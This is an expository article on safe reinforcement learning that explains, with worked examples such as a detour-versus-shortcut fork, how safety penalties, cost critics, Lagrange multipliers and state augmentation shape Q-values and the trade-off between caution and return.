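# Reward and safety in a single Q-function, and the trade-off between caution and return

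## What does a Q-function measure, and where can safety enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that tracks progress on the task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each available action, in each state. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should earn a high total reward while also avoiding collisions, overheating, overdoses or other harms specific to its setting.

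Many methods account for reward and harm separately. Others combine them in the Q-value, the score an agent uses to rank its actions. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) take the second approach in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their algorithm, Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SafeQIL), isn't given the safety rules, so it has to learn from recordings of people performing a task safely. A single score is convenient because standard learning algorithms can use it with almost no changes. However, it also determines how much progress makes up for a given amount of harm, whether or not the designer intended to set that trade-off.

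### From rewards to Q-values

The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Discounting also reduces the weight of future harm, so with γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts only about 37% as much as the same penalty now.

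The Q-function Q(s, a) predicts the agent's average return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It accounts for future events only through their effect on reward. If a robot loses no reward for hitting a pedestrian, its Q-function gives the same value to a route that hits one as to an equally fast route that avoids them.

A Q-value obeys a short recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, turns the equation into an update. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The learner then nudges its old estimate towards a new target:

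Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets the size of each update. Murphy gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. In the first episode, only the last step acquires a value, 1. In the second, the step before it gets 0.9, and in the third, the step before that gets 0.81. The reward's influence moves back one step per episode. A safety penalty spreads in the same way, so the agent keeps making a dangerous choice until the penalty has reached the step where it makes that choice.

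When the states fit in a table, Q-learning provably finds the best values if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. This condition is a problem when some pairs are crashes, because the agent would have to crash repeatedly. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called the critic estimates the Q-function. The critic produces a value for every state-action pair, but its values for pairs the agent has never tried are extrapolations.

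### A detour and a shortcut

Suppose an agent at a fork must choose between a detour and a shortcut, with no discounting (γ = 1). The detour gives a total reward of 8 and passes only through safe states. The shortcut has three steps, each with a reward of 4, but its middle state may be unsafe. The agent makes no other decisions after the fork. If we work backwards along the shortcut, the Q-value is 4 for the last step, 8 at the middle state and 12 for choosing the shortcut at the fork. If Q-values count only reward, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will always choose the shortcut over the detour.

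Subtracting a penalty from the reward at the doubtful state lowers the value of the shortcut. The two routes tie at a penalty of 4, and any larger penalty makes the detour better. At a penalty of 5, for example, the shortcut is worth 7 and the detour 8. The threshold equals the extra reward the shortcut would earn over the detour without the penalty, so a shortcut with a higher reward would need a larger penalty.

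Some changes to the reward can't do this. Murphy describes potential-based reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning, in which the designer assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. If the doubtful state has a potential of −5 and every other state has 0, the agent loses 5 on entering the doubtful state and gets 5 back on leaving it, so the shortcut is still worth 12. Designers like this kind of shaping because it doesn't change the best policy. A safety penalty is meant to change it, so passing through the doubtful state must result in a net loss.

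### How a gap in Q becomes a gap in probability

So far the agent has always taken the best-scoring action. Many current algorithms use a soft policy instead, which favours high Q-values but keeps some randomness. The best known is soft actor-critic (SAC), which SafeQIL also builds on. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) defines the weight on that bonus as the temperature α. In a given state, the policy should maximise

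Σ π(a) (Q(a) − α log π(a))

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives Q(a) − α log π(a) = constant, and therefore

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/α)

Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). The original paper, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), derives the algorithm from a procedure that alternates between estimating the current policy's Q-values and moving the policy towards this distribution. The paper proves that the exact version of this procedure converges to the best policy in the class under consideration. The practical algorithm uses neural networks to approximate this procedure.

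Only differences between Q-values matter in the formula. The shortcut's Q-value is 4 higher than the detour's, so with α = 1 the odds of choosing it are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, and the agent takes it about 98% of the time. Murphy tabulates the same gap with values of 7 and 3 and gets the same probabilities. A higher temperature reduces the effect of a given gap. At α = 4 the shortcut's share falls to 73%, while as α approaches 0 the policy goes back to always taking the best action. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on these choices as dividing α by ten, so nobody can judge whether a safety penalty is large without knowing the temperature.

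Under this formula, a soft policy gives every action a nonzero probability, including unsafe ones. With a penalty of 5, the detour ranks first, but the agent still takes the shortcut on 27% of trips. With a penalty of 10, it takes the shortcut on 0.25% of trips, or one in 400. To be taken reliably, the safe action must not only rank first but also have a Q-value that exceeds the others by a margin that is large relative to α.

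### Cost and the constrained Markov decision process

A penalty makes harm and reward interchangeable. The standard formal treatment of safety does not. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the ordinary model one or more cost functions, which count harm separately from reward, and a limit for each. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem as follows, for a single cost c with limit d:

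maximise the expected return, subject to expected discounted total cost ≤ d

The cost might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Policies that stay within the cost limit are feasible, and the agent looks for the best of them.

If the doubtful state at the fork has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the best feasible policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, for an average return of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.4. No policy that always makes the same choice can match this return within the limit, so an optimal policy for a CMDP may have to choose at random.

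In this example, the constraint is satisfied even though one trip in ten still passes through the doubtful state. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same limitation for a chemical process with a maximum temperature. The CMDP keeps the expected cost below a threshold over many episodes, but any single episode may still overheat. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call limits on expected cost soft constraints (unrelated to soft policies) and contrast them with hard constraints, which forbid any violation at any step. Some harms call for hard constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, since exceeding it once can wreck the hardware. Hard constraints are difficult to learn, so engineers often enforce them with a separate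 filter that blocks unsafe actions.

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, replacing the reward r with r − λc turns the CMDP into an ordinary, unconstrained problem with a penalty on cost. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. Many algorithms adjust it during training, raising it while cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below. At the fork, the right value of λ is 4, where the two routes tie and the agent can mix them. Below 4, an agent that always takes the best action uses the shortcut on every trip, and above 4 it never does. A soft policy changes more gradually, and with α = 1 it reaches the one-in-ten rate when λ is about 6.2.

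All of this assumes that the learner can observe the cost, but in SafeQIL's setting it sees only the task reward from the environment, written r_d. It therefore constructs a substitute for the cost, a safety reward r_s, which is zero or negative and penalises the agent for being in a state that looks unsafe. This safety reward is an estimate that can be too harsh or too lenient on a given state, and the learner cannot use the true cost to correct it.

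### Where safety can enter

A designer can add safety at several points. A penalty goes into the reward, and the Bellman update carries it back to every action that leads to the unsafe state. A gate, a factor between 0 and 1, shrinks the task reward or the future value when a state or action seems unsafe. Xu and colleagues count the future value as 0 wherever predicted cost is over the limit, which would leave the shortcut with only the 4 from its first step. A cap acts on the Q-value directly. For example, Papadopoulos and Vouros push down the value of an action in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of a matched step from the demonstrations. The designer can also leave the reward Q-value alone and train a second critic to predict cost, as in *SGPC* (2026), which pairs a reward Q-value with a cost Q-value and a limit.

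With a second critic, the two routes at the fork have reward values of 12 and 8 and cost values of 1 and 0. Mixing a penalty or a discount for unsafe states into the rewards instead gives each route a single, blended Q-value. SafeQIL combines such a blend with a cap, and Papadopoulos and Vouros call the result the "promise" of an action. Blending loses information, because a value of 7 could belong to a safe route with a return of 7 or to a risky one with a return of 12 and a penalty of 5, and the policy treats the two alike. If the designer later decides that the penalty should have been 8, the old Q-values are of little help, because they don't show how much of each value was penalty. Two critics keep reward and cost separate, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing an action based on both values.

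### Two meanings of "conservative"

Researchers use "conservative" in two senses that are easy to confuse in work on safety. A conservative policy avoids risk, which is what Papadopoulos and Vouros mean when they worry about "very conservative policies" that never go anywhere the demonstrators did not. A conservative critic gives deliberately low value estimates where data are scarce, and Papadopoulos and Vouros also use the word this way when they compare SafeQIL with other algorithms. It is clearer to call the first caution and the second pessimism.

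Pessimism addresses a technical problem in learning from a fixed set of past data. The agent cannot test its estimates, and because it picks the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to pick ones that the critic has overrated. Among the fixes Murphy describes, conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions found in the data. Two other methods, MOPO and MOReL, learn a model of the environment and penalise the agent where the model is unreliable. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty term from the reward, while MOReL sends the agent to a dead-end state with low reward. Murphy reports that conservative Q-learning can be too pessimistic, so that agents waste the start of later, live training on undoing estimates that were too low.

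None of these fixes takes harm into account, and pessimism can even make an agent more reckless. Suppose a log contains thousands of trips along the shortcut and only a handful along the detour. A pessimistic critic might lower the detour's value from 8 to 3 for lack of data and leave the well-documented shortcut at 12, so the agent would prefer the riskier shortcut even more strongly than before. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that if the data include unsafe actions, a policy may break the cost limit because it stays close to the data. Conversely, an agent with ample data on both routes and perfectly accurate estimates will still take the detour if its cost limit is strict enough.

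When the data contain only safe behaviour, pessimism also encourages caution. A state missing from the data may be unsafe, so a low estimate there partly serves as a safety penalty. SafeQIL depends on its demonstrations containing only safe behaviour.

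## When does a penalty for unsafe states make safe actions rank first?

At the fork, any penalty above 4 ranked the detour first. We could calculate that threshold because we knew what each route was worth, which a designer rarely knows in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that is large enough in every state. To calculate it, the designer needs only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time an agent can delay a disaster it can no longer avoid.

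### A penalty that is always large enough

Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the states that count as safety violations, such as a car touching a pedestrian. (SafeQIL has no such list.) A state that isn't on the list is irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. For example, a speeding car a few metres from a pedestrian can't stop in time even with full braking. An unsafe action is one that leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. The key assumption is that a violation follows within H steps of an unsafe action. For the car, H is about the number of steps it takes to brake to a standstill.

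For the proof, they make violations permanent. An agent that enters a violation state stays there for ever and receives −C at every step. Everywhere else, its reward lies between r_min and r_max, and each action has a single, certain outcome. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max on each of the first H steps and −C from then on, so its Q-value is at most

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid violations for ever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, so its Q-value is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to rank first if its worst case beats the unsafe action's best case. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

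C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.73 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. A penalty as small as 0.11 can be enough because the agent receives it at every step forever. On arrival in the violation state, that stream of penalties is worth about −10.6, while the agent can earn at most 9.6 in the ten steps beforehand. For H = 500, the stream has to be worth about −15,000, because discounting shrinks anything 500 steps away to less than 1% of its size. These figures are usually higher than necessary, since they come from comparing the highest-reward unsafe path with the lowest-reward safe one.

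The threshold also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the threshold for H = 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11. An agent that loses a point at every step may get a higher return by crashing early if a crash ends the episode without a further penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related problem in a robot training method that scales down all reward when the robot violates a constraint. The scaling also shrinks penalties, so a robot that violates one constraint is penalized less for other undesirable behavior. The method avoids this by making every reward term zero or positive, so that scaling can never increase the reward.

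The derivation assumes that outcomes are deterministic. When they are random, a safe action may also lead to the penalty C, so raising C lowers its value too. Suppose one action has a 4.9% risk of an immediate violation and another has a 5.1% risk of a violation ten steps later. After discounting at γ = 0.99, the second risk counts as 4.6%, so raising C favors the second action even though it is riskier.

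Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix. An action counts as safe if a careful enough policy can keep the risk of ever reaching a violation below p, and any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also note that q cannot exceed p, so the formula as written never applies. The argument works if there is a clear gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose safe actions carry a risk of at most 1% and all others cause a violation within ten steps at least half the time. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the same reasoning gives a penalty threshold of about 1.24, compared with 0.11 when outcomes are certain.

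### One penalised critic against separate safety critics

Thomas and colleagues used the bound to build an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate ten-step sequences, and trains a SAC agent on a mixture of real and simulated experience. It recalculates C during training from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and sets the value of every violation state to −C/(1 − γ).

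A second theorem allows for errors in the model. Suppose the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the critic computes values from the worst of them. If some action still has an estimated value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the top-ranked action is safe. The theorem doesn't cover the version of SMBPO that the authors tested, which averages over several models because they found that using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

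They ran each method with five random seeds on four simulated robots: a hopper, a running cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended at the first violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Some of the standard tasks also give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. The authors removed this bonus because it would already have rewarded safety.

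The methods compared with SMBPO included three that use a separate safety critic, and a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on risk during training. SMBPO matched or beat their returns with a fraction of their violations. This doesn't show that one critic is better than two, because SMBPO could also practise in a learned model and these methods could not. The comparison with MBPO, the same algorithm with C = 0, is a better test of the penalty itself. MBPO learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but had more violations.

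The penalty formula also meant that SMBPO didn't need the tuning that the Lagrangian method did. For each task, the authors tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the Lagrangian method's main setting, and chose 1,000 on two tasks and 1 on the other two. When they set C by hand instead of using the formula, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

### Safe value functions

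*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) approaches the same question through viability theory, a branch of control theory. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable, so the irrecoverable states are those outside the kernel where failure has not happened yet. In this version, failure incurs a single penalty p and ends the run.

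A value function is safe, in their sense, if every policy that is optimal for it meets two conditions. The policy must avoid failure from every state in the kernel, and it must earn as much as any failure-avoiding policy can. The authors prove that if failure always comes within T steps of leaving the kernel, there is a finite threshold p* above which every penalty produces a safe value function. With time in discrete steps, they give

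p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R is the highest reward available outside the kernel. D is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or stays outside it, minus the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The bracket measures how much an agent could gain by leaving, and dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a failure that may be T steps away.

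The threshold can vary enormously with the design of the reward. The authors illustrate this with a simplified satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and γ = 0.6:

- If the satellite earns 1 for resting at its target height and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough.
- If it earns 1 whenever it is close to the target height, whatever its speed, it can collect reward on its way to a crash. The penalty then has to be about 111.
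- If it loses reward for moving fast and for firing its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136, because some of the manoeuvres that keep it safe are now expensive.

Because p* grows exponentially with T, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest event in a chain that leads to failure. If a robot is driving along a shelf, it is better to penalise it for going over the edge than for hitting the floor. Raising γ towards 1 also helps the penalty influence the earlier decision that caused it. But if safe states have negative rewards, a higher γ also gives more weight to future negative rewards, and beyond some point the threshold rises again.

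In theory, overshooting p* does no harm. An optimal policy that starts in the kernel never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and its return is the same whether p is slightly or far above p*. Raising p further only lowers the values of actions the agent was already avoiding. Likewise, the detour at the fork is worth 8 whether the penalty on the shortcut is 5 or 500.

### Why an oversized penalty can still hurt

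That argument requires a value function that can take any value in any state. A neural network can't do this, because it uses the same weights for every state, and fitting a very low value in one state can disturb its estimates in others. Suppose the safe actions near a cliff are worth between 40 and 50 and going over is worth −10,000. A 1% error in the value of going over is 100, ten times the range of the safe actions' values. If even part of that error affects the estimates for the safe actions, it can change their ranking. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can also lead to poor exploration. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values.

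In practice, the best penalty is probably the smallest one that makes safe actions rank first. Augmented Lagrangian methods, a family of techniques from classical optimisation, look for it by adjusting the penalty step by step. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, the Lagrange multiplier in deep reinforcement learning may grow too fast and start to oscillate unless the method is tuned for each task.

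A soft policy needs a different analysis, which Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) provide in *Viability of Future Actions*. As at the fork, no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions. However, for any temperature α and any tolerance δ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viability kernel at or below δ. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every state of the kernel is safe. This is useful because engineers often deploy only the most likely action after training.

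The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. To limit the shortcut to 1% of trips at the fork, the penalty must reach 4 + α ln 99, which is 8.6 for α = 1 and 22.4 for α = 4. With any fixed penalty, the unsafe shortcut exceeds that limit once the temperature is high enough.

But a higher temperature also moves the agent's most likely path further from hazards, because the entropy bonus favours states with many safe options. In one experiment, the reward drew a pendulum towards a tilt of 40 degrees, from which its motor was too weak to recover. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and coped with more noise in their actions. In another experiment, with a penalty of 500 for falling, a hopping robot became more robust but slower as the temperature rose. In some cases it learned to stay safe by standing still and collecting the reward for staying upright,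 without doing the task.

### When some risk is acceptable

So far the aim has been to avoid failure altogether. If the designer accepts a small risk instead, there may be no penalty that produces the desired policy. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this in *Safe Value Functions* with an example even simpler than the fork. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or it can take a reward of 1 and fail. With γ = 0.1, an agent that chooses failure with probability θ has a discounted return of 0.1θ and a discounted risk that is also 0.1θ. If the risk budget is 0.01, the best policy within it has θ = 0.1. With a penalty p on failure, the agent maximises

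0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

This is highest at θ = 1 for any p below 10, so the agent always fails, and at θ = 0 for any p above 10, so the agent never fails. At exactly 10, it is 0 for every θ, so the desired policy is optimal, but so are always failing, never failing and every mixture of the two. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 would not change which policies are optimal.

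The fork had a similar tie at λ = 4. We should expect ties like this whenever the best policy for a CMDP has to randomise, because once a penalty has turned the CMDP into an ordinary MDP, a random choice between two actions can be optimal only if they have the same value.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with the same problem. A robot moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. If the robot tosses a fair coin for every move, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

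Suppose the designer replaces the two requirements with rewards. The robot earns 1 for each step at R₀, λ₁ at R₁ and λ₂ at R₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot returns to R₀ every second step. It then spends only half its time at R₁ and R₂ together, when two thirds is required. If either λ₁ or λ₂ is above 1, the robot does best by staying permanently at the place with the highest reward. If both are 1, it earns the same everywhere and every policy is optimal. No choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one.

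The weights λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 are nevertheless the correct multipliers for the constrained problem. Once we subtract the required third from each of the two constraint terms, every policy scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 per step, which is the share of time the best policy spends at R₀. The multipliers give the optimal value but don't identify a policy that achieves it. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same difficulty for teams of agents that must divide their time between areas. At the best multipliers, all areas carry equal weight, so an agent that never leaves one area can score as well as one that visits them all.

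### Giving the policy a memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the policy is given many values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns the best response to each. During use, each multiplier rises when the robot has spent too little time in the corresponding place and falls when it has spent more than enough. The multiplier thus tracks how far behind the robot is, and the robot changes its behaviour when the shortfall becomes large.

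In the long run, the robot provably meets every requirement with probability 1 and earns an average reward within a small margin of the optimum. The margin shrinks with the step size of the multiplier updates. No fixed setting of the multipliers gives a good policy, so the robot has to keep updating them for as long as it runs. In a test on the three-place task, the robot switched between never staying at R₁ and always staying there. Its long-run average met the target of one third, although no period of ten steps did.

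A standard method that adjusts the multipliers and the policy together also switched back and forth, but it had to relearn its policy after each change, and in one case it reacted about 8,000 periods late. In a larger test of the augmented policy, the robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs met these requirements.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, apply the method to as many as 1,000 agents that share an electricity grid. Each agent follows a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and neighbours exchange their multipliers until they roughly agree. With this exchange, the agents stayed within the grid's capacity and met their demand, at costs within 0.2% of a centralised controller's. Without it, they stayed within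 capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely. The method assumes that one agent's actions don't change another's state. It also limits only average use, so it can allow brief overloads. These may be acceptable on a power grid, but if the unsafe event is a collision, the multiplier rises only after the first one has happened.

The designer can also put the cost into the state. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the agent a safety budget at the start of each episode and include the remaining budget in the state. Each unsafe step reduces the budget. If it falls below zero, the agent incurs a very large cost n at every step from then on, as a finite substitute for an infinite penalty. The Bellman equation still holds for the enlarged state, so standard algorithms work unchanged. They prove that, as n grows, the optimal values approach those for an infinite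 penalty, which would rule out exceeding the budget in every episode. They also found that a policy trained with one budget could work with others. Training on randomly chosen budgets can produce a single policy for a range of budgets.

This replaces a limit on the average with a limit on every episode. Suppose each trip from the fork is an episode with a budget of 0.1. The shortcut uses 1, which would exceed the budget, so the agent always takes the detour and earns 8 per trip, compared with 8.4 for the randomising policy. If an episode instead covers ten trips with a budget of 1, the agent can take the shortcut once and the detour nine times, for an average of exactly 8.4 per trip. It no longer needs to randomise because it can see how much of the budget it has already used.

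Later work builds on the same idea. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce violations during training, and *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems based on power systems, includes a version of Sauté RL among its baselines. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a running total of violations, z, to prove strong guarantees for problems with finitely many states. At each step, they change the reward to

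r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is zero while the agent is in credit, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. Its slope acts like a multiplier that starts at zero, rises as violations accumulate and stops at a fixed maximum.

This looks like the potential-based shaping that made no difference at the fork, but here the agent can't leave z behind. Over a whole run, the changes add up to −Φ of the final total, so an agent that ends in debt permanently loses reward.

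Over T steps, the algorithm's total violation and its total shortfall in reward both grow roughly as √T, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. Yu and colleagues present it as the first computationally efficient method with this rate in their general setting. A changing multiplier makes such a proof harder, because every update changes the rewards and therefore all the values the agent has to estimate. Including z in the state keeps the reward function fixed.

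### Hazards that the agent can cross and leave

The bounds on C and p* both assume that a failure is final, but an agent can escape many hazards. A robot may drive through a puddle, just as the agent at the fork passes through the doubtful state. Once out, the agent stops incurring the penalty C and can go on earning reward.

We can adapt the bound of Thomas and colleagues by assuming that the agent spends just one step in the hazard, H steps from now, and earns r_max at every other step. The unsafe action is then worth r_max/(1 − γ) − γ^H(r_max + C), and the safe action certainly ranks first if

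C > (r_max − r_min)/((1 − γ)γ^H) − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step must exceed the following values:

| Delay H | Agent stuck in the hazard for ever | Agent leaves after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 110 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 272 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,219 |

For a delay of ten steps, the penalty has to be about a thousand times larger. A designer who took 0.11 from the original formula and applied it to puddles would barely penalize them. Massiani and colleagues likewise note that their threshold is higher but still finite when failure isn't final, because discounting limits how much reward the agent can collect afterwards. As γ approaches 1, that limit disappears and the threshold in the formula above grows without bound.

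The original set-up also doesn't teach an agent how to leave a hazard. When violations are permanent, every action in a violation state has the same value, −C/(1 − γ), so the values don't steer an agent in a puddle toward the nearest edge. A penalty for each step inside the puddle does, as long as training continues after the agent enters. If every violation ends the episode, the critic has no recoveries to learn from.

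The proofs compare unsafe actions with a policy that can avoid failure forever, but no such policy exists if random disturbances could push the agent into a hazard from any state. Massiani and colleagues expect a failure penalty to lead to worse policies in that case, and suggest a limit on risk instead. A designer may also tolerate an occasional crossing. Both cases require a non-zero risk budget, which brings back the problem of ties.

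Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, combine a penalty with a record of the cost so far. An agent whose total cost stays within the limit pays nothing. Once it exceeds the limit, it pays λ times its entire cost, including the part it had incurred before. The authors show how large λ must be for the optimal policy to satisfy different kinds of limit. If the chance of exceeding the limit may be at most δ, it is enough for λ to be at least

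(best return with no limit − best return if no episode may exceed the limit) / (δ × limit)

Halving the permitted chance therefore doubles this value. The result guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, though the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

They tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid with pits that the agent could cross. Each pit carried a safety cost of between 1 and 1.5, and the limit on expected cost was 2. Reaching the goal added 100 to the reward, each step reduced it by 1, and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. Averaged over five runs, both versions of the method stayed within the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Of the two other safe methods tested, one earned more reward but exceeded the limit by more than twice the permitted cost, and the other was slower and also exceeded the limit.

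The penalty was only partly responsible for this result. The SAC-based version also trained a separate critic to predict future cost and used it to rule out actions. With that version, values of λ from 1 to 10 worked well on the grid, while 0.001 was little better than no penalty. According to the paper, a designer may still have to tune the starting value of λ and its lower limit for each new environment.

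## Should safety be a gate or have a value function of its own?

If the environment provides a cost at each step, a designer can train a second critic, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' agent, to estimate the total discounted cost that will follow an action. This cost critic, Q_c(s, a), satisfies the same Bellman equation as the reward critic, Q_r(s, a), with costs in place of rewards.

Lagrangian methods subtract a multiple of the cost value from the reward value. Other methods leave the reward value unchanged and use the cost value to block actions. Xu and colleagues' Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) has two critics but uses the cost critic as a gate on the reward critic.

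### Subtracting cost from reward

A Lagrangian method favours actions with a high value of

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. If λ is fixed and both critics use the same discount factor, this difference equals the Q-value for the blended reward r − λc. The two critics then rank actions exactly as a single blended critic would. At the fork, λ = 5 gives the shortcut a score of 12 − 5 × 1 = 7, just as a penalty of 5 did.

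Keeping the values separate does make λ easier to change. If the designer raises it from 5 to 8, the shortcut's score drops to 4 at once. The new score is exact only because the agent makes no decisions after the fork. In longer tasks, Q-values estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. A new λ changes that policy, so both critics have to learn new values.

To adjust λ, the algorithm runs the current policy, measures its average cost per episode J, and compares it with the limit d:

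λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

With a limit of 25, a step size η of 0.035 and an average cost of 50, λ rises by 0.875. Many implementations use advantages instead of Q-values. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's actions in that state. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO code library, combines the reward and cost advantages as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which action ranks first, but it stops the policy updates from growing with λ.

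The right λ varies a lot between tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ on each of four simulated navigation tasks: following a circle, reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The λ needed to meet the limit rose with difficulty over the first three tasks, then dropped for the hardest. Raising λ further kept reducing return. The tasks' rewards were not on a common scale, so some of the variation in λ may come from the units.

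Some tasks may have no suitable penalty setting. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight settings from 0.3 to 1,000 to find those that kept at least 75% of the return achieved without a penalty. When a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, even 0.3 reduced the return below that threshold.

In tests by Spoor and colleagues, adjusting λ automatically matched the best fixed value on the two easier tasks and earned more reward on the two harder ones. It also made training less cautious, because λ started near zero and the agents learned to earn reward first and brought their cost down afterwards. That is fine in a simulator, but a real robot could be damaged before λ has risen far enough.

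### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the average cost falls from 50 to 40 to 30 as the agent learns to be safer. All three are above the limit of 25, so λ keeps rising. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, when no further correction is needed. The high penalty then drives the cost well below the limit, so λ falls for a long time and the agent becomes unsafe again.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the objective itself. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the best multiplier λ minimises λ(d − c), which is a straight line in λ. The best λ is therefore the largest value allowed when the cost is above the limit and zero when it is below, even with perfect cost estimates. The paper's remedy includes a quadratic term, which turns the line into a curve whose single lowest point shifts gradually as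 the cost changes.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use an older remedy from control engineering. The usual update to λ responds only to the accumulated excess cost. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so that λ can respond earlier and ease off sooner. The resulting PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller set a new record on the Safety Gym benchmark.

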